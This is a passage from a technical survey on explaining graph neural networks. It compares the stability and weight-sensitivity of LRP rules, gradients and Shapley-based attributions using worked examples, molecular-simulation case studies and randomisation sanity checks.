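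*GOAt* corrects for biases by subtracting what the activation factors would contribute if all inputs were zero, which helps with saturation. In the earlier infection network, S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), two sick neighbours switch the ReLU off, and GNN-LRP gives neither any relevance. With no sick neighbours, the ReLU is on and contributes −1 to the score. *GOAt* divides this −1 equally between the neighbours and subtracts it, so each gets 1/2. The attributions add up to the real score minus the score for an empty input, as completeness requires.

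In its experiments, *GOAt* treats the node features as constants and reports one score per edge. It found these scores more consistent across similar graphs than those of competing methods. But the equal division loses the order of the edges, so the scores do not show which edges formed a walk together. Each new architecture also requires a new derivation by hand.

### Two-body and three-body terms in molecular simulations

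Simulations of molecules need a function that gives the energy of every arrangement of particles. Traditional functions add up separate terms that a physicist can inspect, such as the attraction between two particles. A neural network potential is a GNN that predicts the energy directly, without such terms. *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) uses GNN-LRP to recover such terms.

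They grouped the walks by the particles visited. The two-body relevance of a pair is the sum over walks that visit both particles and no others, and the three-body relevance of a triplet is defined the same way. In the path graph with a sum readout, the single nodes get 1, 0 and 2, the pairs A–B and B–C get 3 and 6, and the triplet gets 3, for a total of 15.

The networks studied here use SiLU, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU, so the relevances do not add up exactly to the energy. Bonneau and colleagues therefore report the relevances without an energy unit. Their sign and shape can be compared with physics, but not their size.

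The first systems were liquid methane and liquid water, with each molecule simplified to a single bead. For each liquid, the team trained two networks with different architectures. Both learned that beads repel each other at very short distances, and both water networks learned a stabilising interaction near the most common distance between neighbours. Relevance also fell to zero at long distances, but the architecture forces this, so it is weak evidence of learned physics.

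Three-body relevance was close to zero for methane but substantial for water, where hydrogen bonds make the angles between molecules matter. In water, the strongest stabilising triplets had angles of around 60 degrees, which Bonneau and colleagues associate with molecules in the gaps of the usual tetrahedral arrangement. Consistent with this contrast between the liquids, a simpler model with only pair interactions reproduced the structure of methane but not the angles in water.

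The analysis also showed that one methane network had wrongly learned a few stabilising three-body terms for beads only 3.15 ångströms apart, where repulsion should dominate. The training data contained very few such arrangements, and the simulations looked normal because the two-body repulsion was about ten times as strong.

The third system was NTL9, a protein fragment with 39 amino acids, each represented by one bead. In its folded state, the strongest stabilising pairs lay in the β-sheets, where strands of the protein run side by side. In two partly folded states, stabilising relevance was missing from different sheets, which matches two folding routes known from earlier simulations.

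Bonneau and colleagues then replaced the amino acid leucine at position 30 with the larger phenylalanine. The relevance scores became less stabilising for contacts throughout the neighbouring helix and for some sheet contacts that did not involve the changed amino acid. The team chose this position because laboratory experiments had already shown that it helps to stabilise the protein, so the result confirms known physics and does not yet test whether the method can predict the effect of an unfamiliar mutation.

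## Why a decomposition can be more stable than a gradient

Bonneau and colleagues treated the change in relevance after a mutation as information about the protein. That is safe only if the attribution is stable, meaning that it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays nearly the same.

Published claims about the stability of decompositions conflict. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that LRP avoids discontinuous explanations because it does not rely on gradients. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) lists sensitivity to small input changes as a weakness that decompositions share with gradient methods. Both claims are too general, because propagation rules differ widely in stability. LRP-0 equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so the two are equally stable.

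### Defining stability

Let E(x) be the list of attributions for an input x. A common definition requires that for all inputs x and x′ in a small neighbourhood,

distance between E(x) and E(x′) ≤ C × ‖x − x′‖

The smallest C for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of the explanation in that neighbourhood. If the attribution jumps at some point, no finite C exists, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can then change the attribution by a fixed amount.

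The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures the average case. It defines "explanation drift" as the expected distance between the explanations before and after a small random change, and a reliability index as 1/(1 + drift). If the distance is not normalised, the index depends on the scale of the scores. For example, a drift of 1 gives an index of 0.5, but multiplying all scores by ten would lower the index to 0.09.

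The node features, the edges and the trained model can each change. A feature such as an atom's charge can change by any amount, but an edge is either present or absent, so the smallest change to the edges is to add, delete or move one. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) defines stability for features and edges together. It adds slight noise to a node's features, rewires the node's edges with a small probability, or does both. An explanation is stable if it moves by at most a very small distance under changes that do not affect the prediction.

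Sengupta and colleagues use a separate version of their index when a model is retrained or trained further, comparing explanations of the same input from successive versions of the model. Duval and Malliaros define robustness over both similar inputs and similar models. They explained predictions of a GCN and a graph attention network on Cora, and found an overlap of 0.76 between the two sets of most important features and nodes (the size of the intersection divided by that of the union). The two networks may really use different features, so the remaining difference need not be instability.

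Conservation requires a decomposition's attributions to add up to the score, so if the score changes by 0.2, they must change by at least 0.2 in total. Gradients can stay the same when the score changes. In the path graph, raising C's feature from 2 to 2.1 raises the score from 6 to 6.2 and C's contribution from 4 to 4.2, but the gradients stay at 2, 3 and 2.

### The argument from bounded shares

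The input affects the gradient of a ReLU network only by determining which ReLUs are open. While the same ReLUs stay open, the network is a linear function and its gradient is constant. The possible inputs therefore fall into regions, each with its own gradient. The gradient can jump at the border between two regions, even though the score is continuous there because the output of the ReLU that switches approaches 0 from both sides.

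A decomposition can avoid the jump that a gradient makes when a neuron switches off, because it divides up the score. A neuron's relevance is its output times a factor from the layers above. If that factor stays bounded, the relevance approaches zero as the output does. The propagation rule passes this relevance down in shares. If the absolute values of these shares never add up to more than a fixed multiple B of the relevance's absolute value, the shares also approach zero, so they do not jump when the neuron switches off.

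The argument therefore requires a finite B, which not every rule has. For a ReLU neuron without a bias:

| Rule | Largest possible B |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | no limit |
| LRP-epsilon | sum of the absolute contributions, divided by ε |
| LRP-gamma | 1 + 2/γ |
| Alpha-beta | α + β |
| z-plus | 1 |

The limit for LRP-gamma follows from the fact that the neuron is active. Let P be the sum of its positive contributions and N the size of its negative ones. The absolute shares per unit of relevance add up to

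((1 + γ)P + N) / ((1 + γ)P − N)

Since the neuron is active, N is smaller than P, and replacing N by P gives the upper bound (2 + γ)/γ. This is 3 for γ = 1 and 9 for γ = 0.25. For γ = 0, the rule reduces to LRP-0 and there is no upper bound.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* finds this smoothing in LRP-gamma. When a ReLU closes, the gradient's multiplier jumps from 1 to 0. LRP-gamma's multiplier falls gradually to 0, because it is the neuron's output divided by its input sum recomputed with larger positive weights. The review compares this to SmoothGrad, though LRP needs only one backward pass. In the review's timing test on the image network VGG-16, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, while integrated gradients, with 25 evaluations per explanation, produced 5.8.

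These limits multiply across layers, so three layers of LRP-gamma with γ = 0.25 could in principle turn a relevance of 1 into shares with a total size of 9³ = 729, though this would require nearly complete cancellation in every layer. For z-plus, the limit remains 1 at any depth.

### The cancellation example

In this example, a node sums the features of two neighbours, p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 0.9). It then weights the first feature by +1 and the second by −1, and applies a ReLU. The output is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If q's second feature rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the ReLU's input becomes −0.1 and the output becomes 0. Every method in the table below then assigns 0 to both neighbours, so the total change in each method's attributions equals the sum of their absolute values before the rise.

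| Method | p at first | q at first | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| LRP-epsilon (ε = 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.95 |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 1) | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.26 |
| z-plus | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The score changes by 0.1, so z-plus changes by the minimum that conservation allows. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also change by 1.9, because they equal gradient times input when there are no biases. The plain gradient has two entries for each neighbour, and all four go from +1 or −1 to 0, a total change of 4.

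The next table shows which methods jump at the border, where q's second feature reaches 1 and the neuron switches off. It gives the sum of the absolute attributions as the feature approaches that value.

| q's second feature | Output | LRP-0 | LRP-epsilon | LRP-gamma | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.18 | 0.030 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.999 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
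| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LRP-0 jumps from almost 2 to 0, while the other three rules fall to 0 gradually. Decomposition alone therefore does not guarantee stability, which depends on the rule.

The total change also depends on the parameters ε and γ. With ε = 0.001, which is so small that it only prevents division by zero, the total change under LRP-epsilon is 1.88, nearly the same as under LRP-0. With γ = 0.25 instead of 1, the change under LRP-gamma is 0.61.

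The methods also differ in relative terms when a neuron is one of many, as it usually is. In the table, all the attributions fall to zero, a 100% change for every method, so the differences between methods could mostly reflect the size of their attributions. Suppose another neighbour, r, adds 1 to the score through a neuron of its own, so the score falls only from 1.1 to 1. When the absolute attributions are rescaled to add up to 1, the total change is 1.31 for gradient times input, 0.42 for LRP-gamma and 0.18 for z-plus. Gradient times input first ranks p level with r and then gives p nothing, while z-plus gives r over 90% of the relevance both times.

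The size of the change in the input matters more. If q's second feature rises only from 0.9 to 0.95, the neuron stays on and the order of the methods is quite different:

| Method | Total change |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | 0.05 |
| z-plus | 0.05 |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 1) | 0.12 |
| LRP-epsilon (ε = 0.1) | 0.30 |

LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma spread the effect of a neuron switching off over a range of inputs, so within that range they change faster than gradient times input. Very small perturbations in an experiment may not switch any neurons, and the gradient would then appear perfectly stable. The argument for decompositions applies to perturbations large enough to switch neurons.

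### What the GraphSVX objection gets right

Duval and Malliaros claim that decompositions are sensitive to small changes but do not test this, since none of the six methods in their robustness comparison passes relevance backwards through the network. The claim holds for LRP-0 but not for z-plus in the cancellation example. Shrikumar and colleagues note that gradient times input keeps the jump at a neuron's threshold, so LRP-0 keeps it too. In the earlier example of ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10, while integrated gradients from a zero baseline rise from 0 without a jump.

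GraphSVX approximates Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a node over all orders in which the nodes could be added. In the cancellation example, p alone gives an output of 1, q alone gives 0, and both together give 0.1. Adding p first raises the output by 1 and adding it second raises it by 0.1, so p's Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The value for q is −0.45. After q's feature rises to 1.1, the values are 0.5 and −0.5. The total change is only 0.1, as small as for z-plus, and q's negative value still shows that it cancels p, which z-plus does not show because it gives q 0 both before and after.

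This stability requires extra computation. The number of node combinations doubles with each additional node, so GraphSVX has to sample them, and Duval and Malliaros themselves say that sampling usually reduces robustness. They report a variance in accuracy below 0.1 across nodes that play the same role in a planted pattern. This result compares different nodes, so it provides little evidence of stability under small changes to one input.

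### Where bounded shares are not enough

The argument covers a ReLU that switches off. Decompositions can still jump for other reasons.

The z-plus rule can be less stable than gradient times input when it leaves a neuron's bias out of the denominator. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), and its inputs change from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001). The output is 1.001 both times, but z-plus assigns all of it to the first input before the change and all of it to the second input afterward. The attributions change by a total of 2.002, compared with only 0.002 for gradient times input. The shares never exceed the neuron's relevance, but the rule divides a large relevance according to two tiny contributions. In a GNN with biases, a node whose features are almost all zero can cause this problem.

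With maximum aggregation, if two neighbours send messages of 1 and 0.99, a rule that follows the maximum gives all the relevance to the first neighbour. When the second message rises to 1.01, all the relevance moves to the second neighbour. The relevances change by 2.01 in total, although the output rises by just 0.01. Gradient times input jumps in the same way. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the messages reduces the total change to about 0.01.

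An output neuron usually has no ReLU, so its score can be negative. With contributions of 1 and −1.9, the score is −0.9. LRP-gamma with γ = 1 divides by 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and produces shares of −18 and 17.1. The limit of 3 doesn't apply here because its derivation assumed a positive sum. Using LRP-0 at the output avoids the problem because it divides by the score itself, so the shares equal the contributions, 1 and −1.9.

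### Do gradients shatter in a GNN?

A single neuron switching off causes one jump in the gradient, but in a deep network a small change of the input may switch many neurons, whose effects combine. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled Brownian motion, a random path on which neighbouring values are close together. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

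They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is 1/2ᴸ in a plain network, where L is the number of layers between a neuron and the output. The gradient is a sum over paths through active ReLUs, and two gradients are correlated to the extent that they share paths. The proof assumes that each input activates half the neurons in each layer and that a quarter of the neurons in each layer are active for both inputs. Half of the neurons active for one input are then also active for the other, so each layer halves the correlation.

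For a GNN with two to six layers, the formula gives correlations between 0.25 and 0.016. These values would suggest severe shattering, but they apply to two unrelated inputs. Two versions of the same graph with slightly different features share many more active neurons. If 95% of the active neurons stay active in each layer, the same calculation gives the following correlations:

| Layers | Half stay active | 95% stay active |
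|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.74 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.29 |

Depth here means the number of ReLU layers, which can exceed the number of message-passing steps. A six-layer GIN with two ReLU layers in each step has twelve, and the correlation would then be 0.54. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay. For two unrelated inputs and six layers, they raise the correlation from 0.016 to 0.18, even without normalisation.

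The theorem concerns fully connected networks at the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They also observed shattering in convolutional networks, but did not study GNNs, which apply the same weights at every node. In their experiments without batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values over a batch of examples, the share of neurons active for both inputs rose with depth, which would make the gradients more alike. Shattering is therefore a plausible cause of unstable gradients in very deep networks but a weak one in most GNNs. LRP-0 would not help in either case, since it multiplies the same shattered gradient by the input.

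### A bound on the gradient's instability

Agarwal and colleagues derived a limit on how much the gradient can change in a GNN. Their proof uses one message-passing layer, a linear classifier and a softmax. The layer has a softplus activation, ln(1 + eᶻ), which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. Let Wₐ be the matrix that the layer applies to the explained node's own features, V the classifier's weights, y the correct label as a list with a single 1, and ŷ the predicted probabilities. If the node's features change from x to x′, then

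‖gradient at x′ − gradient at x‖ ≤ K ‖x′ − x‖

K = ‖y − ŷ‖ × ‖V‖ × ‖Wₐ‖²

By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of the prediction error y − ŷ, the classifier's weights, the slope of the softplus and Wₐ. Agarwal and colleagues hold the prediction fixed, so only the slope changes between x and x′. The slope of a softplus is a sigmoid, which changes by no more than its input does, and that input changes by at most ‖Wₐ‖ × ‖x′ − x‖. Multiplying this by the Wₐ already in the gradient gives a bound proportional to ‖Wₐ‖², so doubling Wₐ quadruples the bound.

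This result supports keeping weights small, but its scope is narrow. It doesn't cover the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, because no finite K would work. The activation matters a lot in the cancellation example, where the gradient changes by a total of 4 with a ReLU, 1.85 with a softplus whose corner is ten times as sharp as the standard one, and 0.20 with the standard softplus.

Also, the bound is for the gradient of the training loss, while most attribution methods explain the score. As the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, y − ŷ and K both approach 0, even if the gradient of the score remains unstable. The proof also drops the term for the neighbours, on the assumption that rewiring is rare. It therefore covers changes to the explained node's features but not to its edges, although the paper's definition of stability includes both.

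For deeper networks, Agarwal and colleagues multiply K once by the norm of each additional weight matrix, without a separate derivation. One factor per matrix can be too few, because the weights in a second layer both multiply the gradient and determine how fast that layer's slope changes, so their norm can enter squared.

Even a correct upper bound can be far above the actual instability. If every softplus receives a large positive input, the network is almost linear and its gradient hardly changes, however large the weights are. A method with a higher bound may therefore be more stable in practice. The paper gives separate bounds for GraphMask, which learns which edges a network can do without, and for GraphLIME, which fits a simpler model around a node. It gives none for a decomposition, so its theorems cannot be used to compare the stability of decompositions and gradients. Myana, Jha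 and Wu (2026) also give a bound, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, but it depends on Lipschitz constants that they acknowledge are generally intractable for deep networks.

Experiments with images are consistent with the smoothness argument. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) added random noise to images and correlated the explanations before and after. Gradient explanations changed the most, those from gradient times input and integrated gradients changed by similar amounts, and those from LRP and guided backpropagation changed noticeably less. Training a network with a softplus and other measures for robustness raised the correlations for the gradient-based methods by about 30 to 40 percentage points and also improved LRP. Users can therefore gain some stability by changing the network instead of the attribution method.

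### Changes to edges

Bounded shares help much less when an edge changes, because the set of walks changes for every method. Deleting the edge between B and C in the path graph removes the walks B→C→B, C→B→B and C→C→B, which are three of the seven walks to the output. C's contribution falls from 4 to 0 under gradient times input and under every conserving rule. Adding an edge between A and C to the original graph creates two new walks, A→C→B and C→A→B, and raises A's contribution to 3 and C's to 6.

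In these cases the score changes too, but an attribution may have to change even when the score does not. Suppose the graph also contains an isolated node D with the same feature as C, and the edge B–C moves to B–D. The score is still 6, but C's contribution falls from 4 to 0 and D's rises from 0 to 4, a total change of 8. This would count as severe instability in a test that only checks whether the prediction stays the same. But D now contributes what C did before, so an attribution that still credited C would be wrong.

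In the cancellation example, deleting the edge from q raises the output from 0.1 to 1. LRP-0, LRP-gamma and z-plus then all assign 1 to p and 0 to q. The attributions change by a total of 0.9 under all three rules, so z-plus no longer has an advantage.

Normalisation extends the effect to walks that do not use the changed edge. If the path network averages instead of summing, A contributes 0.28 and C 0.56. Attaching a new node with a feature of 0 to B lowers these to 0.19 and 0.38, because B now averages over four nodes instead of three. With sum aggregation, the new node would leave both contributions unchanged.

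### Stable explanations that say nothing

An explanation that gives every node the same number for every graph is perfectly stable, with a Lipschitz constant of 0 and a reliability index of 1, but it is useless. Stability can therefore only help to choose between methods that are about equally faithful to the model.

Real methods can come close to this extreme. In the benchmark of Sengupta and colleagues, mutual information and a kernel-based measure of dependence were consistently more reliable than gradient-based and Shapley-based methods. Both describe how features and outputs are related across a whole dataset and, as Sengupta and colleagues note, do not produce attributions for individual predictions. Their stability is therefore no evidence that they explain any one prediction well.

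Myana and colleagues built a method that lets the user adjust this trade-off. At each point on the path from a baseline image to the real one, it divides the change in the score among the pixels, with weights given by a softmax of their squared gradients divided by a temperature τ. Their bound on the instability caused by changes in these weights is proportional to 1/τ. On image networks, the method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best one. But as τ increases, the weights become more equal, until every pixel receives the same share whatever the image contains. Myana and colleagues found by experiment that τ = 3 worked for several networks.

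Propagation rules can also be stable because their explanations depend too little on the model. *When Explanations Lie* reports that several methods that modify the backward pass, including LRP and excitation backpropagation, fail sanity checks that test whether an explanation depends on the network's weights.

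## How unimportant parameters affect an attribution

An attribution can also have the opposite fault of depending heavily on weights that hardly affect the prediction. The plain gradient has this fault because it includes each weight at full size, even when the input that the weight multiplies is small.

### Deleting a weight

A weight is an unimportant parameter for a graph if setting it to zero changes the graph's score by less than a chosen threshold, such as 10% of the score. For a whole dataset, one can average the change over all graphs.

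The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a node computes a score by summing the features of its two neighbours, then weighting the first feature by 8 and the second by 1. If the neighbours have the features (0.01, 0) and (0, 1), the score is 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, and deleting the weight of 8 lowers it by about 7%, to 1. In another graph, the first neighbour has the features (1, 0) and the second is unchanged. The score is then 9, and deleting the same weight lowers it by about 89%.

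If 99 graphs in a dataset are of the first kind and one is of the second, the average fall is 8.2%. The weight is then unimportant for the dataset, although it supplies most of the score in one graph. If the two kinds are equally common, the average fall is 48%, and the weight is important for the dataset but unimportant for every graph of the first kind. An attribution explains a single prediction, so the single-graph definition is the relevant one here.

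Deleting weights one at a time can also miss joint effects, as removing inputs one at a time does in the infection network with two sick neighbours.

### A large weight on a small input

In the first graph, the gradient is 8 for the first feature and 1 for the second. However, the first feature contributes only 0.08 to the score, or 7%, while the second contributes 1. Sensitivity analysis gives both neighbours the same value, 8² + 1² = 65, although the second neighbour contributes 93% of the score.

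The gradient correctly measures how the score reacts to the first feature, because raising that feature by 1 would add 8 to the score. But an increase of 1 is 100 times the feature's present value. The gradient's ranking also depends on the choice of units. If the first feature is a length of 0.01 metres, measuring it in centimetres changes the feature to 1 and its weight to 0.08. The gradient then ranks the second feature higher, although the network's predictions and the two contributions, 0.08 and 1, stay the same.

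Multiplying by the input therefore removes the distortion. Because the network is linear, gradient times input, LRP-0, integrated gradients and occlusion all give 0.08 and 1. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the gradient's instability grows with the size of the weights, so the weight of 8 also raises that bound.

In deeper ReLU networks, LRP-0 passes the following share of the score back along the weight wⱼₖ:

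aⱼwⱼₖ × ∂S/∂zₖ = wⱼₖ × ∂S/∂wⱼₖ

The right-hand side estimates how far the score would fall if the weight were deleted, and it is exact if the deletion does not switch any ReLU on or off. For a weight that the network uses only once, a small effect on the score therefore means a small share of the relevance.

A GNN applies the same weights to every message, so removing a weight lowers the score by the sum of its contributions over all messages, and these can cancel. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1, and two neighbours have the features (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), where the first feature is an electric charge. The charges add up to zero, so the score is 1 with or without the weight 3. However, the weight is unimportant only while both neighbours are present. Gradient times input gives the neighbours 3.5 and −2.5, which is correct because removing the first neighbour would lower the score from 1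 to −2.5.

### What the other rules discard

LRP-epsilon scales all of a neuron's contributions by the same factor, so it does not selectively reduce small ones. With ε = 0.1, it multiplies both contributions in the (8, 1) example by 1.08/1.18, or 0.92, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The factor was 0.5 in the earlier cancellation example because the contributions nearly cancelled. A contribution of 0.08 keeps only 44% of its value if it is a neuron's sole input, but 92% beside a contribution of 1.

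LRP-gamma and z-plus change nothing in this example because both contributions are positive. We can see what they discard by adding a third neighbour with a third feature of 1 and a weight of −0.5, which brings the score to 0.58.

| Weight | Change in score if deleted | LRP-0 | LRP-epsilon (ε = 0.1) | LRP-gamma (γ = 1) | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
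| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.43 | −0.17 | 0 |

Deleting the negative weight would nearly double the score, yet z-plus gives its input no relevance. LRP-gamma gives that input about a third of its contribution. Both rules filter by sign instead of size, so neither removes the small contribution of the weight 8. Users who want to remove it have to set a threshold or down-weight the feature using domain knowledge.

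### Pruning tests

One way to detect the distortion is to change the network without changing its predictions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a test of this kind by Kindermans and colleagues, in which any change in the explanation counts as unwanted sensitivity. A pruning test applies the same idea by deleting unimportant weights and comparing the attributions before and after.

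In the (8, 1) example, deleting the weight 8 changes the gradient from (8, 1) to (0, 1). The sum of the gradient's entries falls by 89%, while the score falls by 7%. Gradient times input changes by 0.08, the same amount as the score.

Decompositions can also fail such a test. The earlier network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) always outputs x₁ if both features are positive or zero. Deleting both of x₂'s weights therefore never changes the score, although deleting only one of them does. With both features at 1, the attributions of x₁ and x₂ are:

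| Method | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 1) | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 0 |
| z-plus | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Here two weights that together have no effect take half of the score away from x₁ under z-plus.

A different problem with LRP-epsilon is that rescaling weights can change its attributions without changing any prediction. In a network without biases, multiplying all weights into a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing all weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But if the neuron's weighted inputs summed to 0.1 before, they now sum to 1, so with ε = 0.1 it passes on 91% of its relevance instead of 50%. The gradient and the other rules give the same attributions as before.

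### Attributions that ignore important weights

An attribution that never changed would pass every pruning test, so it is also necessary to test whether attributions change when they should. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests. The first replaces trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer downwards or in a single layer at a time, and compares the attributions before and after. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its attributions with those of a network trained on the real labels.

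In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and checked whether the attribution maps changed. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did, while the guided backpropagation maps changed little or not at all. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when early layers were randomised. In their own run, the maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer.

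The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on the measure. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline came from the input, which stays the same while the gradient changes.

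This effect can be strong on graphs with sparse features. Each paper in Cora has 1,433 features, one for each word in the vocabulary. If a paper contains 20 of those words, gradient times input assigns zero to its other 1,413 features in any network, trained or random. Two attributions can then look alike mainly because they share these zeros.

### Why z-plus loses information from later layers

Sixt and colleagues showed mathematically why z-plus fails the randomisation test. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix of non-negative fractions. A product of many such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change the size of the attributions, and sometimes their overall sign, but not how they are distributed over the inputs.

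For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. The backward pass starts with a relevance of 1 at one of two classes:

| Layers passed | Starting from class 1 | Starting from class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
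| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 6 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.571, 0.429 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the classes to 30% of its previous size. With negative shares, the difference can grow instead. If each neuron passed 1.5 times its relevance to one input and −0.5 times to the other, as LRP-0 allows, every layer would double the difference. The shares in z-plus are never negative and add up to 1. This kept z-plus stable in the cancellation example, but it also makes z-plus lose information about the class.

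The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit as the number of layers grows. In that limit, every neuron must pass on some relevance, and any two neurons must have at least one input in common. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by starting the backward pass from two random vectors and computing the cosine similarity of the results. With only six layers, the median similarity under z-plus was above 0.999999. On a deeper image network, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

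The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged in the experiments, although its shares can be negative. LRP-0 did not converge. The theorem does not cover LRP-gamma, which approaches z-plus as γ grows. When LRP-0 was used for the last dense layers of one network and alpha-beta for the others, the maps responded to randomisation, but mostly in how strongly each region stood out, not in the details within it. The contrastive version of excitation backpropagation, which Pope and colleagues applied to molecules, changes only the rule for the final layer. According to Sixt and colleagues, it increases the difference between classes without solving the underlying problem.

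Convergence can take only a few layers, so it could affect GNNs too, but probably in a different form. Sixt and colleagues note that in convolutions that mix only the features at one position, each position converges separately. By the same reasoning, relevances in a GNN should converge first among the features of each node, and across nodes only as far as messages mix them. Parts of a graph with no path between them would never mix. A z-plus explanation of a GNN might therefore still distinguish between nodes after losing most of the information about which of their features favoured the class.

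Yuan and colleagues consider LRP explanations more trustworthy because the method works directly with the network's parameters. The convergence result weakens this argument because the z-plus formula contains the weights of every layer, but the attribution it produces may hardly depend on the weights of the later layers.

### Objections to randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an explanation should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change when the weights are randomised. They observed that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods in randomisation tests, but were better at predicting how blurring the most relevant parts of 1,000 images affected the classifier. They give two main reasons for this conflict.

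First, a method that produces noisy maps gets a good score even if the noise has nothing to do with the weights. Binder and colleagues prove that the usual similarity measure is close to its minimum when two maps are uncorrelated, as maps of random noise are.

Second, randomising the top layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore a feature, it cannot affect the output whatever the top layers are, so a faithful attribution stays at zero. Skip connections also carry information past the randomised layer. In one image network, randomising a single layer left the scores of 1,000 classes clearly correlated with their original values, so the explanations should have been similar too.

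Large activations also tend to remain important. In the (8, 1) example, the two inputs are 0.01 and 1. If we replace both weights with random draws from the same normal distribution centered on zero, the second input still makes the larger contribution 99.4% of the time. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for groups of neurons.

The path graph is an extreme case. If the weights of its two layers are any positive numbers w₁ and w₂, the contributions of A, B and C are 2w₁w₂, 0 and 4w₁w₂. Their shares are always 33%, 0% and 67%, so gradient times input would fail a test that compares normalised attributions, even though it is exact for every choice of weights.

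Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can only show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all. Several of them helped to develop LRP, and they admit that their own evaluation method, changing the image, gives the network unnatural inputs. Their objections do not refute the convergence proof, however. A map that is nearly the same for two classes cannot show what favours one over the other, whatever the similarity measure.

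Test results also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images with more than one object and trained networks to classify only one of them. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed the test on this task, and their maps highlighted the object that determined the label. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that methods such as guided backpropagation show what input information a network uses, so they can be useful even though they don't measure how much each input contributes.

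### Randomisation tests on GNNs

Randomisation tests on GNNs seem to be rare in work from 2025 and 2026. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed one in *GNN-VIEW*, which presents a tool they built for inspecting weather and ocean models. They gave a weather-forecasting GNN random weights five times and compared the attributions for a hurricane forecast, 50 random predictions and 50 predictions with large errors. They avoided rank correlation for the attribution maps because the many values near zero would have inflated it.

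For both integrated gradients and gradient times input, the trained network's attributions resembled those of the random networks less than the random networks' attributions resembled one another. This comparison is better than a raw correlation because it shows how much similarity the architecture and input produce without training. The attributions had almost no correlation with the input itself, although the ranking of weather variables partly followed the size of their values.

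The test supports these two methods but provides little evidence about decompositions, since the only LRP rule it included was LRP-0 in its gradient form. Lucatelli and colleagues also randomised all layers at once, so the result cannot show whether the attributions depend on the later layers in particular.

*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.27 between explanations of a trained detector and those of a randomised one. The explainer is also a trained network, and only the detector's weights were randomised, so some similarity was to be expected. The paper therefore warns against comparing this number with results for other types of explainers.

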